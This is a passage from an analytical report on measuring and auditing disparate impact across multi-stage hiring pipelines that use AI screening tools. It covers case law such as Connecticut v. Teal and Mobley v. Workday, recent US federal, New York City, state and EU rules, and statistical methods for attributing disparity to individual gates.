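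The agencies' introduction to the guidelines in the Federal Register (1978) describes a dispute over that second outcome. Employers argued that a process with no adverse impact overall breaks no law, even if one component has an adverse impact. Employee representatives replied that the right to equal opportunity belongs to individuals, so hiring some members of a minority cannot excuse discrimination against other members. In 1979 the agencies explained that the bottom line was "not a rule of law". It guided their decisions to start enforcement action, but did not apply to complaints from individuals.

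### Connecticut v. Teal

The Supreme Court settled the dispute in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Winnie Teal and three colleagues, all Black, had worked provisionally as welfare supervisors for the state of Connecticut for almost two years. They sued after failing a written test that they had to pass to keep their posts.

More than a year later, and about a month before the trial, the state chose permanent supervisors from those who had passed. It considered past performance, supervisors' recommendations and, to a lesser extent, seniority. It also applied what the appeals court called an affirmative-action programme to ensure a significant number of minority supervisors. The table combines the test results from the opinion with promotion figures from a Cato Institute article.

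| | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate ÷ White rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the test | 48 | 259 | – |
| Passed the test | 26 (54.2%) | 206 (79.5%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted, as a share of those who passed | 11 (42.3%) | 35 (17.0%) | 2.49 |
| Promoted, as a share of all who took the test | 11 (22.9%) | 35 (13.5%) | 1.70 |

The test clearly failed the four-fifths rule, and the gap is too large to attribute to chance ($z$ is about 3.8). Over the whole process, Black candidates had the higher promotion rate. That advantage is based on only 11 promotions and is not statistically significant ($z$ is about 1.7), but the totals show no sign of a disadvantage. The state argued that its balanced result was a complete defence. The federal government supported the state, arguing that the test had not deprived a disproportionate number of Black candidates of promotion.

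The Court rejected the defence five to four. Justice Brennan, writing for the majority, relied on the wording of Title VII, which forbids practices that deprive "any individual" of employment opportunities. Teal and her colleagues lost their chance to compete when they failed the test, and promoting other Black candidates did not restore it. Brennan compared the case to an earlier one in which an employer refused to hire women with preschool children. Women made up 75% to 80% of the people hired for that job, but this did not make the rule lawful.

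After the decision, Connecticut could still defend the test by showing that it was related to the job. A balanced workforce could still help an employer show that it had not discriminated on purpose, but intentional discrimination was not at issue in this case.

Justice Lewis Powell argued in the dissent that disparate-impact claims depend entirely on figures for groups. The plaintiffs had used their group's pass rate at an early stage to prove discrimination, but objected when the state used the same group's promotion rate to disprove it. In Powell's view, there was no disparate impact if the process as a whole did not harm the group. He predicted that employers would abandon tests or pay for expensive studies to justify them, and that state and local governments with little money might hire by quota.

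The dissent is right that an impact ratio describes groups. Nobody can tell from the table which of the 22 Black candidates who failed would have passed a fairer test. But the total cannot show whether a particular requirement shuts people out. Candidates who would do the job well but are bad at that kind of test gain nothing from a later preference for members of their group who passed. An auditor needs to measure both the total and each gate, because the total shows accumulated disadvantage but can hide barriers at individual gates.

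### When no single gate is to blame

Teal could point to one test, but disparity in a pipeline may be spread over several gates. Since 1991, Title VII has set out three steps for disparate-impact cases. The plaintiff must show that a particular employment practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact. As an exception to the first step, the court may treat a whole decision process as one practice if the plaintiff shows that its elements are "not capable of separation for analysis".

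Suppose 300 people from group A and 300 from group B apply for a job. The first gate passes 150 from group A and 128 from group B. Of these, the second gate passes 75 from group A and 54 from group B.

| | Ratio of B's rate to A's | $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| First gate | 0.85 | 1.8 |
| Second gate | 0.84 | 1.3 |
| Both gates together | 0.72 | 2.1 |

Neither gate alone fails the four-fifths rule or has a statistically significant gap, but the two combined fail the rule and have a significant gap. An employer following the bottom-line approach would find adverse impact in the overall result but not in either gate. A plaintiff who must attribute the disparity to a particular gate would have weak statistical evidence. The exception may not help the plaintiff, because the employer's records separate the gates. An employer without such records is more likely to face a challenge to its whole process.

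### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Federal agencies are withdrawing from this area of law. In April 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14281 to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The EEOC then took down its May 2023 guidance on AI. According to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), that guidance had encouraged employers to check AI tools for adverse impact regardless of intent.

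On June 4, 2026, the EEOC adopted a national enforcement plan that focuses on disparate treatment, according to CalChamber's *EEOC Releases New Five-Year National Enforcement Plan* (2026). Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that the commission has also decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact. Kalpana Kotagal, the commission's only Democratic appointee, objected that employers increasingly use AI tools that can contain "inherent biases".

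Five days after the plan, the Justice Department issued the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The opinion concludes that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers to make decisions based on race to avoid liability. It reads Title VII as treating a disparity only as a sign that intentional discrimination is likely. Under that reading, an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and plaintiffs must prove that the practice itself, rather than outside factors or the employer's other practices, caused the disparity.

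The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion also disputes the second step of the bottom-line approach. Under the guidelines, an employer whose total process shows adverse impact must look for the component responsible, but the Office considers that search the challenger's job. If courts agreed, a low cumulative ratio would prove little by itself, and pipelines like the two-gate example above would be especially hard to challenge. The opinion still allows statistics as one piece of evidence of intentional discrimination.

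As Crowell & Moring points out, the opinion does not have the force of law, and employers can still be liable for disparate impact. That would change only if Congress amended Title VII or the courts reinterpreted it. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former agency leaders called the opinion a risk to employers.

Federal agencies are withdrawing the guidelines one at a time. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, removed them from its regulations effective July 31, 2026, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. The Department of Labor's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* (2026) withdrew the version for federal contractors, effective October 26, but left other agencies' versions in place. The EEOC's version matters most to private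 employers. Its proposed rescission had reached the White House for review by October, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, and the commission planned for it to take effect in January 2027.

What happens to the record-keeping rules may matter more to auditors than what happens to the four-fifths rule, which anyone with the data can still apply. The record-keeping rules require employers to keep records that allow analysis of selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity, and without those records nobody can calculate a stage ratio or a cumulative ratio. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the commission plans to repeal these rules through a separate proposal, which must first go through public comment. The article advises employers to keep the records anyway, because private plaintiffs and state agencies can still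 bring claims and the records may be an employer's best defence.

### New York City's audit of one tool

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is the best-known law that specifies exactly what auditors must calculate. An employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates in advance.

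If the tool selects people, the auditor calculates a selection rate and an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and each combination of the two. If it gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the sample's median in place of the selection rate. The law does not cover age or disability, sets no minimum ratio, and does not require an employer to stop using a tool that does badly in the audit.

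The median is a poor substitute for the cutoff an employer uses. With the smaller of the two rating gaps in the 1996 promotion simulation, the published ratio, which is calculated at the median, would be about 0.85. If the employer interviewed only the top 5% of the same candidates, the ratio would be 0.66.

The choice of data creates another gap. Auditors normally use historical records of people the tool has assessed, but may use test data if there are too few records. The records can come from several employers, and combining them can hide disparities at particular positions, as it did at pymetrics. The audit also leaves out people who dropped out before the tool assessed them, and does not follow those the tool recommended. On a platform like micro1, an audit of the interview scores would miss the applicants who never completed an interview, the recruiter's shortlist and the hiring manager's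 decision. An employer with two covered tools would publish two sets of stage ratios but would not have to connect them.

Many tools may fall outside the law. Under the city's rules, the law applies only if a tool's output is the sole basis for a decision, counts for more than any other criterion, or can override conclusions drawn from other factors. An employer can conclude that its recruiters give a score less weight than that, and outsiders have little way to check.

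Student investigators for Lucas Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024) searched for the required documents from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law and how many did not use a covered tool.

The New York State Comptroller's audit of the city's enforcement, published in December 2025, found at least 17 potential cases of non-compliance among 32 companies where the responsible city department had found only one. The department relied mainly on complaints but had received only two in two years. When the auditors tested the city's telephone hotline, staff misdirected three-quarters of their calls about automated hiring tools. Candidates who do not know that software rejected them are also unlikely to complain, so the small number of complaints is weak evidence that employers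 comply.

### California, Illinois, Colorado and the European Union

State rules mostly prohibit discriminatory results without specifying how to calculate them. California's civil-rights regulations on automated decisions, in force since October 2025, apply the state's existing discrimination law to AI hiring tools. They do not require a bias audit, but a court can consider whether an employer tested its tools, how good, recent and broad the tests were, and how the employer responded to the results. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years. Because breadth counts, an audit of only one gate would presumably be weaker evidence in a dispute about the whole pipeline.

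Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating in hiring or promotion. An older Illinois law requires reporting that comes unusually close to measuring a pipeline. Employers that rely only on AI analysis of a video interview to decide who gets an in-person interview must report each year the race and ethnicity of the applicants who do and do not get one, and of those they hire. These figures can be used to calculate a stage ratio for the AI gate and a cumulative ratio from that gate to the job, but only by race and ethnicity, and they leave out anyone lost before the video interview.

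Colorado's rules have been less stable. A 2024 act would have required employers to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" and to assess the impact of each high-risk AI system every year. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026 after failing to agree on a revision, so the 2024 text may not match what employers there must do.

The European Union's AI Act classes software as high-risk if it is used to filter job applications, evaluate candidates or decide promotions. Suppliers will have to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it. Employers will have to monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell candidates that they are using it. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to December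 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

The Act does not prescribe an impact ratio, and its duties apply to each AI system separately. If one company supplies the résumé screen and another the AI interview, each must assess its own product, but neither has to calculate the combined effect of the two products. Only the employer is likely to have the records from both.

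### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched US case about AI hiring concerns one supplier's tools at many employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software, and all of them rejected him. In 2023 he sued Workday in federal court in California, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and argues that its customers make the hiring decisions.

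In July 2024, the court allowed Mobley to pursue the claim that Workday was liable as an agent of those employers because they had allegedly delegated part of the decision to its software. In May 2025, it let the age claim proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over could choose to join. Although they had applied for different jobs, the court considered that they shared a central question, whether Workday's recommendation system had a disparate impact on older applicants. In July 2025, it extended the collective to people screened by HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired. These rulings determined who could sue and over what, but did not decide whether the software discriminates.

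The practice at issue is a gate that many pipelines share, so the most relevant figure is the stage ratio of older to younger applicants at that gate. A Local Law 144 audit would not include this ratio, because that law does not cover age. The federal retreat affects this claim less than it would a claim about race, because age claims fall under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, and the Office of Legal Counsel expressly left disparate impact under that law out of its opinion.

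## How to audit a whole pipeline

An employer could publish a bias audit of every tool it uses and still not know its cumulative ratio. Calculating that ratio takes little more than careful record-keeping across all the gates. Finding which gate caused a disparity is harder and usually takes experiments as well as records.

### Building the record

For a single position, an auditor can proceed as follows.

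1. Fix the entry cohort as everyone who applied between two dates, including people who later withdrew. If hiring is continuous, follow every applicant for the same length of time. Otherwise a group whose decisions take longer will seem to do worse.
2. Give each applicant one identifier that the employer and all its suppliers use, and link that person's records from application to outcome. Count someone who applies twice for the same position once.
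3. List the gates in the order candidates meet them, including unofficial ones. A recruiter who opens only the files above a certain score has created a gate.
4. Save the score, the cutoff and the model version for each decision, along with the data that the model used.
5. Record separately whether each person withdrew, failed a software cutoff or received a rejection from a human. Also note when a recruiter overrode the software, in either direction.
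6. For each group, report the counts, the stage ratio and the cumulative ratio so far, using the same comparison group throughout.
7. Do all this for each position before combining any positions.

The fifth step can change the result a great deal. Suppose an employer invites 400 people from each of two groups, A and B, to an AI interview.

| | Group A | Group B | B's rate ÷ A's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
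| Invited | 400 | 400 | – |
| Completed the interview | 300 (75%) | 240 (60%) | 0.80 |
| Scored above the cutoff | 150 (50%) | 120 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Scored below it, but a recruiter let them through | 15 of 150 (10%) | 3 of 120 (2.5%) | 0.25 |
| Went on to the next gate | 165 (41%) | 123 (31%) | 0.75 |

An audit of the software would find exact parity, yet B's chance of getting from the invitation to the next gate is 0.75 times A's. Withdrawals account for most of the gap, and recruiters' exceptions account for the rest. If the employer's records listed everyone who didn't go on as "rejected", an auditor could not separate the effect of withdrawals from that of exceptions.

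The cutoff in the fourth step should be the one the employer applies. Bommasani and colleagues counted every score above 0.5 as a recommendation in their study of the pymetrics screening games, but some clients split the recommended applicants into two tiers, and others use five. A recruiter who calls only the top tier applies a much stricter cutoff than the one in the study.

Combining positions too early can hide disparities even when the jobs are similar. In the pymetrics data, the overall ratio for Black applicants to computing and mathematical jobs was 0.81, just above the four-fifths threshold, but 15 of the 48 positions tested showed adverse impact.

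Testing many positions creates the opposite problem, false alarms. If 800 positions were all fair, a test at the usual 5% level would still flag about 40 of them. Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sets a stricter threshold so that, on average, no more than 5% of the flagged positions are false alarms. That reduced the 15 computing positions to eight. Kline and colleagues controlled false alarms at the same rate in their experiment with fictitious applications and still identified 23 companies that discriminated against Black applicants. An auditor should report both counts, because an agency deciding where to investigate may reasonably look at positions that fail only the uncorrected test.

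### How precise the cumulative ratio is

Few people reach the end of a pipeline, so chance can have a large effect on the cumulative ratio. Suppose $n_A$ and $n_B$ people enter from the two groups and the employer finally selects $x_A$ and $x_B$ of them. The standard error of the logarithm of the cumulative ratio $R$ is approximately

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{1}{x_A}-\frac{1}{n_A}+\frac{1}{x_B}-\frac{1}{n_B}}$$

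and a 95% confidence interval runs from $R\,e^{-1.96\,SE}$ to $R\,e^{1.96\,SE}$. The table applies this to the earlier example of four gates with a stage ratio of 0.85 each, and to two smaller pipelines with similar selection rates.

| Entrants per group | Selected from A | Selected from B | Cumulative ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 500 | 261 | 0.52 | 0.45 to 0.60 |
| 1,200 | 60 | 31 | 0.52 | 0.34 to 0.79 |
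| 200 | 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.17 to 1.44 |

In the first two rows the whole interval lies below 0.8, so the auditor can conclude that the pipeline fails the four-fifths rule by more than chance would explain. In the last row the interval includes a severe disadvantage for B, exact parity and a sizeable advantage. The auditor can report that B's selection rate was half of A's among the 400 people in this round, but can't tell from these figures whether the pipeline would treat similar applicants the same way again. The figures are also not evidence that the pipeline is fair.

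The precision depends mostly on the number of people selected, so a large pool of applicants doesn't help much if only a few get jobs. The formula is also rough when a group has fewer than about five selections, and fails when it has none. An exact test is better in those cases.

The same formula works for a single gate if $n$ is the number who reached it and $x$ the number who passed. In the example with 10,000 entrants per group, the interval is 0.82 to 0.88 for the résumé screen and 0.76 to 0.95 for the final interview. The gates' squared standard errors add up to the pipeline's, and the final interview contributes 57% of the total. The auditor can therefore be confident that the whole pipeline fails the rule without knowing whether the final interview does.

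Scores can give more precise answers than pass/fail decisions because they use information about everyone who reached the gate. With 200 people each in groups A and B, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in average scores is just large enough to be statistically significant. If the employer passed only the top 5% of the 400, the same difference would produce about 12 passes from A and 8 from B, which chance could easily explain.

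### Dividing the disparity among the gates

All the reasonable ways of dividing the disparity among the gates give similar answers when every gate has the same ratio, but they can disagree when the ratios differ. Suppose 10,000 people from each group enter a pipeline that hires 500 from A and 315 from B, a cumulative ratio of 0.63.

| Gate | Pass rates of A and B | Stage ratio | Share of log cumulative ratio | B's hires if this gate alone were equal |
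|---|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé screen | 50%, 37.5% | 0.75 | 62% | 420 |
| AI interview | 50%, 56% | 1.12 | −25% | 281 |
| Shortlist | 40%, 40% | 1.00 | 0% | 315 |
| Final interview | 50%, 37.5% | 0.75 | 62% | 420 |

The fourth column shows each stage's share of the cumulative disparity, calculated by dividing the logarithm of the stage ratio by the logarithm of the cumulative ratio. The shares add up to 100%, apart from rounding, and don't depend on the order of the gates. The AI interview has a negative share because it favours B and so offsets part of the disparity.

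The last column shows how the number of hires from B would change if B had A's pass rate at one gate and kept its own rates at the others. These changes don't add up to the gap of 185 hires. Equalising the résumé screen alone adds 105 hires from B, and so does equalising the final interview alone. Equalising both adds 245, because the extra people who pass the screen also pass the interview at the higher rate.

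Buis (2017), in *Not All Transitions Are Equal*, offers a third method, developed for research on schooling and family size. It weights the gap in pass rates at each transition by the share of people who get the chance to make it and by how much they gain from passing. For groups A and B with pass rates $a_k$ and $b_k$ at gate $k$, the difference in final outcomes is

$$\sum_k (\text{share who reach gate } k)\times(\text{gain from passing it})\times(a_k-b_k)$$

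where the shares and gains are averages that count both groups equally. In the example, everyone reaches the résumé screen. If only getting the job counts, the gain from passing is the average chance of passing the other three gates, which is 0.53 × 0.40 × 0.4375, or 9.3%. Multiplying that by the gap of 12.5 percentage points gives 1.16 points, or 116 of the 185 missing hires. The final interview accounts for 115 and the AI interview for −46. These contributions add up exactly, and as percentages they are almost the same as the shares of the logarithm.

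The results change if getting partway through the pipeline has some value. An auditor might decide that reaching the final interview without being hired is worth a fifth of a job, because candidates gain practice or contacts. The résumé screen's share then rises to 81%, the final interview's falls to 51%, and the AI interview's is −32%. The auditor can't determine from the data what an interview is worth, so they have to state the value they chose and defend it.

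An auditor should report each contribution in percentage points as well as a percentage of the total, because contributions can look absurdly large as percentages of a total close to zero. In one of Buis's examples, West German women born between 1934 and 1936 who had the school-leaving certificate for university were only 0.4 percentage points less likely to have three or more children than those with vocational training. Their lower chance of having a first child reduced their chance of having three or more by about 2.4 points, but their greater tendency to have more children after the first raised it by about 2.0.

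A gate's contribution can also change because more people reach it. In Buis's Dutch data, the effect of a father's occupation on his son's odds of entering the higher track of secondary school fell between the 1910 and 1990 cohorts. Yet this step's contribution to the overall effect on education rose from about 0.05 to 0.23 standard deviations, mainly because nearly all boys by then went on to secondary school and the higher track had become more common. (The published table gives a higher weight for this step in 1990, but that weight doesn't fit the paper's own total.) An auditor comparing two hiring rounds could likewise find that a gate contributes more to the disparity even though its bias has decreased.

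All three methods describe the records, and none identifies a cause. Buis says that the weights have no causal interpretation. In the earlier example of two gates with correlated scores, evaluators marked B down by 0.3 at both gates, and the stage ratios were 0.76 and 0.88. The first gate accounts for two-thirds of the logarithm of the cumulative ratio. On paper, equalising pass rates at the first gate would raise the cumulative ratio from 0.67 to 0.88, while equalising them at the second would raise it only to 0.76. But in the model, removing the markdown from either gate raises it to 0.81. The two gates are equally biased and equally worth correcting, but the first looks worse because its bias makes the survivors from B stronger when they reach the second.

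### Shadow scoring and replay

Arithmetic can't show how a later gate would treat the candidates an earlier gate rejected, but software lets an auditor test this. In *shadow scoring*, the auditor runs the later gate's model on those candidates without using the scores in any decision. In the two-gate example, scoring everyone this way would lower the second gate's measured ratio from 0.88 to 0.76, the same as the first gate's.

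Running a later gate's model on all applicants, including those rejected earlier, removes the effect of earlier selection. A remaining disparity doesn't prove bias, since the groups may still differ in what the gate measures. The method also requires the later model's inputs for every applicant. A second résumé model can score any résumé on file, but an AI interview can't score someone who never took it. The auditor would have to invite rejected applicants to an interview, and those who agreed might differ from those who refused.

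In a *replay*, the auditor changes one gate and runs the whole cohort through the pipeline again. The auditor might replace or remove the résumé model, or move its cutoff, and then have the later models score everyone who gets through. In the two-gate example, replay would give the correct figure of 0.81 because the pool changes along with the gate.

Bommasani and colleagues could simulate applications to hundreds of positions because pymetrics' models always give the same score for the same game results. They asked for the results of 1,000 applicants but got only 939, because the company had changed its infrastructure over the years. An employer that wants to replay a hiring round should therefore save its models as well as its data. Some screening tools don't give consistent scores, as Privacy International found when it submitted identical CVs more than once. An auditor would need to run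 each application through such tools many times and average the results.

*Workday Case Shows Auditing AI Hiring Tools Is Crucial* (Borhani, 2025) proposes a different kind of replay. The auditor changes the recorded race, gender or age on past applications and checks whether the recommendations change. Borhani, who works for a consultancy, says the method is cheap because it uses data the employer already has. Like a paired-résumé audit, it tests treatment rather than outcomes.

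### Gates where people decide

Replay works only up to the first gate where a person decides, because nobody knows how a recruiter would have judged a candidate they never saw. Newly admitted candidates probably have weaker, or at least different, files than earlier candidates from their group, so an auditor can't safely assume they would pass at the same rate. A statistical model of the recruiter's past choices has the same problem, because it was trained only on candidates who passed the earlier gates.

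The alternative is a *random pass-through*, in which the employer sends a random sample of rejected candidates to the next gate without telling the people judging them who had been rejected. In the two-gate example, 26% of the rejected B candidates and 33% of the rejected A candidates would pass the second gate. Sending 100 from each group would give an interval of about 0.65 to 0.90 for the second gate's ratio among all applicants, and sending 400 from each would narrow it to between 0.70 and 0.83. These intervals assume a cohort large enough that almost all the uncertainty comes from the sample. Software could easily handle the 800 extra interviews, but they would take managers a lot of time, and the workload grows with each further human gate.

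Random decisions also carry legal risks. Lee and colleagues warn that random exploration may be unjustifiable or even illegal in employment, and that giving similar people different results could violate European non-discrimination law. They add that whether people see a random procedure as fair depends partly on how familiar it is. The employer can reduce the risk by adding interview places for the randomly sampled candidates, so that nobody who passed loses an interview, and by giving the sampled candidates a real chance of the job, which would also avoid wasting their time.

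Shadow scores and replays can show whether a model would have passed someone, but not whether that person would have turned up or withdrawn. To find out how a gate affects withdrawals, the employer has to randomly assign applicants to different versions of it, as Avery and colleagues did with recorded and live interviews.

### Matched applications sent through every gate

Another approach is to send matched pairs, like those in paired-résumé audits, through the whole pipeline, as researchers have done with trained actors who apply for the same jobs. *Meta-Analysis of Field Experiments Shows Significantly More Racial Discrimination in Job Offers* (Quillian, Lee and Oliver, 2018) found more than 100 field experiments on racial or ethnic discrimination in hiring, but only 13 that followed applicants through to the job offer. It analysed 12 of these.

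The published version, *Evidence from Field Experiments in Hiring Shows Substantial Additional Racial Discrimination*, reports that majority applicants received 53% more invitations to interview than comparable minority applicants and 145% more job offers. These figures correspond to impact ratios of about 0.65 and 0.41, which imply a ratio of about 0.62 for the stage from invitation to offer. The additional discrimination after the invitation was only weakly correlated with the discrimination before it ($r$ = 0.21). Paired-résumé audits, which usually stop at the first gate, would therefore miss a large part of the disparity and give little indication of where the rest was greatest.

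In these experiments, dividing every stage's cases by the number of original applicants can make discrimination appear to decline from stage to stage. Quillian and colleagues attribute an earlier review's finding of a decline to this error. In their example, 100 pairs of testers ask whether a job is still open. In 20 pairs only the majority tester hears that it is, and in five only the minority tester does, for a net rate of 15%. The 40 pairs in which both hear that it is open then apply, and in ten of them only the majority tester gets an interview. Those ten are 10% of the original 100 pairs, which looks like a decline, but 25% of the 40 pairs that applied.

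In some of the experiments, both testers stopped as soon as one of them failed, so nobody learned how the other would have done. The researchers had to estimate the missing results by assuming that the later disparity would have been the same. An auditor can avoid this by letting each application go as far as it can.

Borhani suggests that employers run matched tests internally, with the supplier's help, and include the human reviewers. This avoids deceiving outside companies, though simulated vacancies may not attract the attention or competition that real ones do. AI interviews are harder to test this way because someone has to answer the questions, and two people's speech is much harder to match than two résumés.

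The sample also shrinks quickly from gate to gate. If 1,000 matched pairs went through the four-gate example, only about 50 applications from A and 26 from B would lead to offers. *Audits as Evidence* (2019) points out that an employer can discriminate without treating any of a study's fictitious applicants differently, because none of them would have got a callback anyway. A few matched pairs with identical results are therefore weak evidence about one employer. The auditor still needs the real cohort's ratios to measure outcomes.

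### Direct and inherited disparity

A gate can also pass on an earlier gate's bias through the candidate's file. A recruiter who applies the same standard to every AI interview report may still favour one group because the reports are biased towards it.

The National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) has a chapter on such cumulative effects, which warns that researchers who find a small effect at each stage may wrongly conclude that discrimination matters little. Disadvantage can build up across stages in one domain (such as hiring, evaluation and promotion), from one domain to another, and from parents to children. Discrimination can also make later discrimination more likely, for example if people who expect rejection invest less in training and so confirm employers' prejudices. The chapter is, in its own words, "necessarily quite speculative", because hardly anyone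 had measured an act of discrimination and traced its effects over time.

Bohren, Hull and Imas (2025), in *Systemic Discrimination*, provide a way to do this. They call it *direct discrimination* when a decision-maker treats people with identical files differently because of their group. *Systemic discrimination* is the disparity that arises because direct discrimination elsewhere has changed the files. *Total discrimination* combines the two. Let $\mu_{AB}$ be the pass rate when the decision-maker applies the rule for group A to the files of group B, and define the other combinations in the same way. Among people who started with equal qualifications,

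$$\underbrace{\mu_{AA}-\mu_{BB}}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{(\mu_{AA}-\mu_{AB})}_{\text{systemic}}+\underbrace{(\mu_{AB}-\mu_{BB})}_{\text{direct}}$$

Suppose a recruiter passes 40% of A and 28% of B, and would pass 30% of B if the names on their files suggested group A. Of the 12-point gap, 10 points come from the files and two from the recruiter. (Starting with B's rule instead of A's can give a somewhat different split.)

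In their first experiment, Bohren and colleagues sent fictitious applications to car companies. Among applicants with no work experience, the callback rate was 13 percentage points higher for those with distinctively White names than for those with distinctively Black names, a relative difference of 90%. Among applicants with one previous job, the gap was four points. But a previous job raised the callback rate by 10 points, and Black applicants would have found it harder to get one. To estimate how much harder, the researchers counted local vacancies and surveyed hiring managers about how often callbacks lead to jobs. They concluded that about half of the total discrimination in the second round came from the first. The estimate combines separate pieces of evidence because fictitious applicants can't gain real experience.

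The second experiment is easier to copy in an audit. A language model wrote recommendation letters for the same résumés under male and female names, and hiring managers then rated three sets of applications.

| Set | Name | Letter written for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Male | A man |
| 2 | Female | A man |
| 3 | Female | A woman |

The difference between sets 1 and 2 is direct discrimination, the difference between sets 2 and 3 is systemic, and the difference between sets 1 and 3 is the total. Managers assigned applicants in set 1 wages 21% higher than applicants in set 3, but the gap between sets 1 and 2 was not significant. Almost all the discrimination came from the letters. An auditor could replace the letters with AI interview reports to measure how much of the disparity in a recruiter's decisions comes from the software.

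People at later gates may not correct for earlier bias, even when they know about it. In a 2023 version of the paper, Bohren and colleagues told hiring managers how earlier discrimination had reduced Black applicants' work experience. The managers still rated those applicants lower, almost entirely because of the missing experience.

An audit's results depend on where it starts. Bohren and colleagues give the example of a doctor who recommends cancer screening based on a nurse's notes. The doctor might slightly favour Black patients over White patients with the same notes. But if the nurse describes Black patients' histories in less serious terms, Black patients could still be less likely to get a recommendation than White patients with the same medical history. Both findings would be correct. Similarly, an audit that starts with the AI interview report will miss bias in the interview, and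 one that starts with the application will miss whatever shaped the applicant's education and experience.

### Missing data and small groups

All of these calculations require knowing people's groups, which many applicants don't state. Suppose 300 people from A and 300 from B state their group, and 150 and 120 of them pass, so the ratio of B's pass rate to A's is 0.80. Another 400 don't state it, and 180 of those pass. Even if the auditor knew that the 400 were half A and half B, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.36, if all 180 were from A, to 2.0, if all were from B. These extremes are unlikely, but they show how much the result depends on assuming that people who don't state their group resemble those who do. Comparing the overall pass rates of the two sets is a useful check, but matching rates (both are 45% here) don't prove that each group's pass rate is the same in both sets.

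Guessing people's groups from their names fills the gaps but adds errors. If groups A and B are the same size, their pass rates are 50% and 35%, and the guesses misclassify 10% of each group, the measured ratio of B's pass rate to A's rises from 0.70 to 0.75. Such errors usually make a disparity look smaller. It is better for the employer to ask every applicant for their group at the start, explain why, and keep the answers where recruiters and scoring models can't access them.

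Comparing groups defined by a combination of characteristics, such as race and gender, can reveal disparities that separate comparisons miss. Suppose a gate passes 50% of White women and Black men but 35% of White men and Black women, with equal numbers in all four groups. Men and women then have the same overall pass rate, as do Black and White applicants, but the ratio of the lowest group's pass rate to the highest is 0.70. Combining characteristics also makes each group smaller, especially at late gates. Bommasani and colleagues tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had stated their race, and many of those positions would have fallen below 30 if the researchers had also split applicants by gender. An auditor can still report the counts for small groups, test them at early gates where they are larger, and combine several rounds of hiring for the same position.

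### People lost before the first gate

A cohort of applicants excludes everyone who never applied. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) notes that auditors can't readily test jobs filled through social networks, which often favour people similar to those already there. It argues that audits therefore underestimate discrimination, and that they usually examine single episodes even though some of the harm builds up over a lifetime.

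Auditors can detect some of these losses. Five of the experiments that Quillian and colleagues analysed began with a phone call to ask whether an advertised job was still open. Employers sometimes told the minority caller that the job was filled but invited the other caller to apply. The researchers counted the minority callers who were turned away as applicants who got no interview, which moved the start of the pipeline back to the first contact. An employer could likewise count people who open an online application but don't finish it, if the first page asks for their demographic group.

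To account for people who never applied, an auditor can compare the applicants with the qualified people in the area where the employer recruits. If women are 40% of qualified local engineers but 25% of applicants, women applied at half the rate of men. The auditor should report this figure alongside the cumulative ratio but not include it in the ratio, because some of those engineers weren't looking for a job. The figure also doesn't show whether few women were interested or few saw the advertisement. To test that, the employer could randomly vary how it places the advertisement and compare who applies.

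## Which gate to correct

Suppose an audit finds the pattern in the earlier example, with 500 hires from group A, 315 from group B, and a stage ratio of 0.75 at both the résumé screen and the final interview. Equalising pass rates at either gate alone would raise B's hires to 420, so there is no numerical reason to prefer one gate over the other. Bower and colleagues got the same result in their two-gate example and suggested that the public might accept a preference for minority candidates more readily at the interview stage than at hiring.

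The two corrections help different people, however, because a later gate cannot select anyone whom an earlier gate removed.

### When a late correction is enough

In the example, 840 members of B reach the final interview. If the employer passed 60% of them instead of 37.5%, it would hire about 500 and restore parity. But the résumé screen rejected 1,250 more members of B than it would have at A's pass rate, and no change to the final interview can help them. Winnie Teal and her colleagues made the same objection to Connecticut's promotion process.

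How many hires are lost to those early rejections depends on how the rejected people would have fared at later gates. Suppose both gates use the same score, which has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in each group, and both mark B down by 0.3. The first gate passes everyone above 0, and the last hires everyone above 1.645, which is 5% of A and 2.6% of B. The first gate has a stage ratio of 0.76 and accounts for 41% of the logarithm of the cumulative ratio. Removing its markdown would add no hires, because the people it wrongly rejects score between 0 and 0.3 before the markdown, far below the hiring cutoff. Removing only the last gate's markdown would restore parity.

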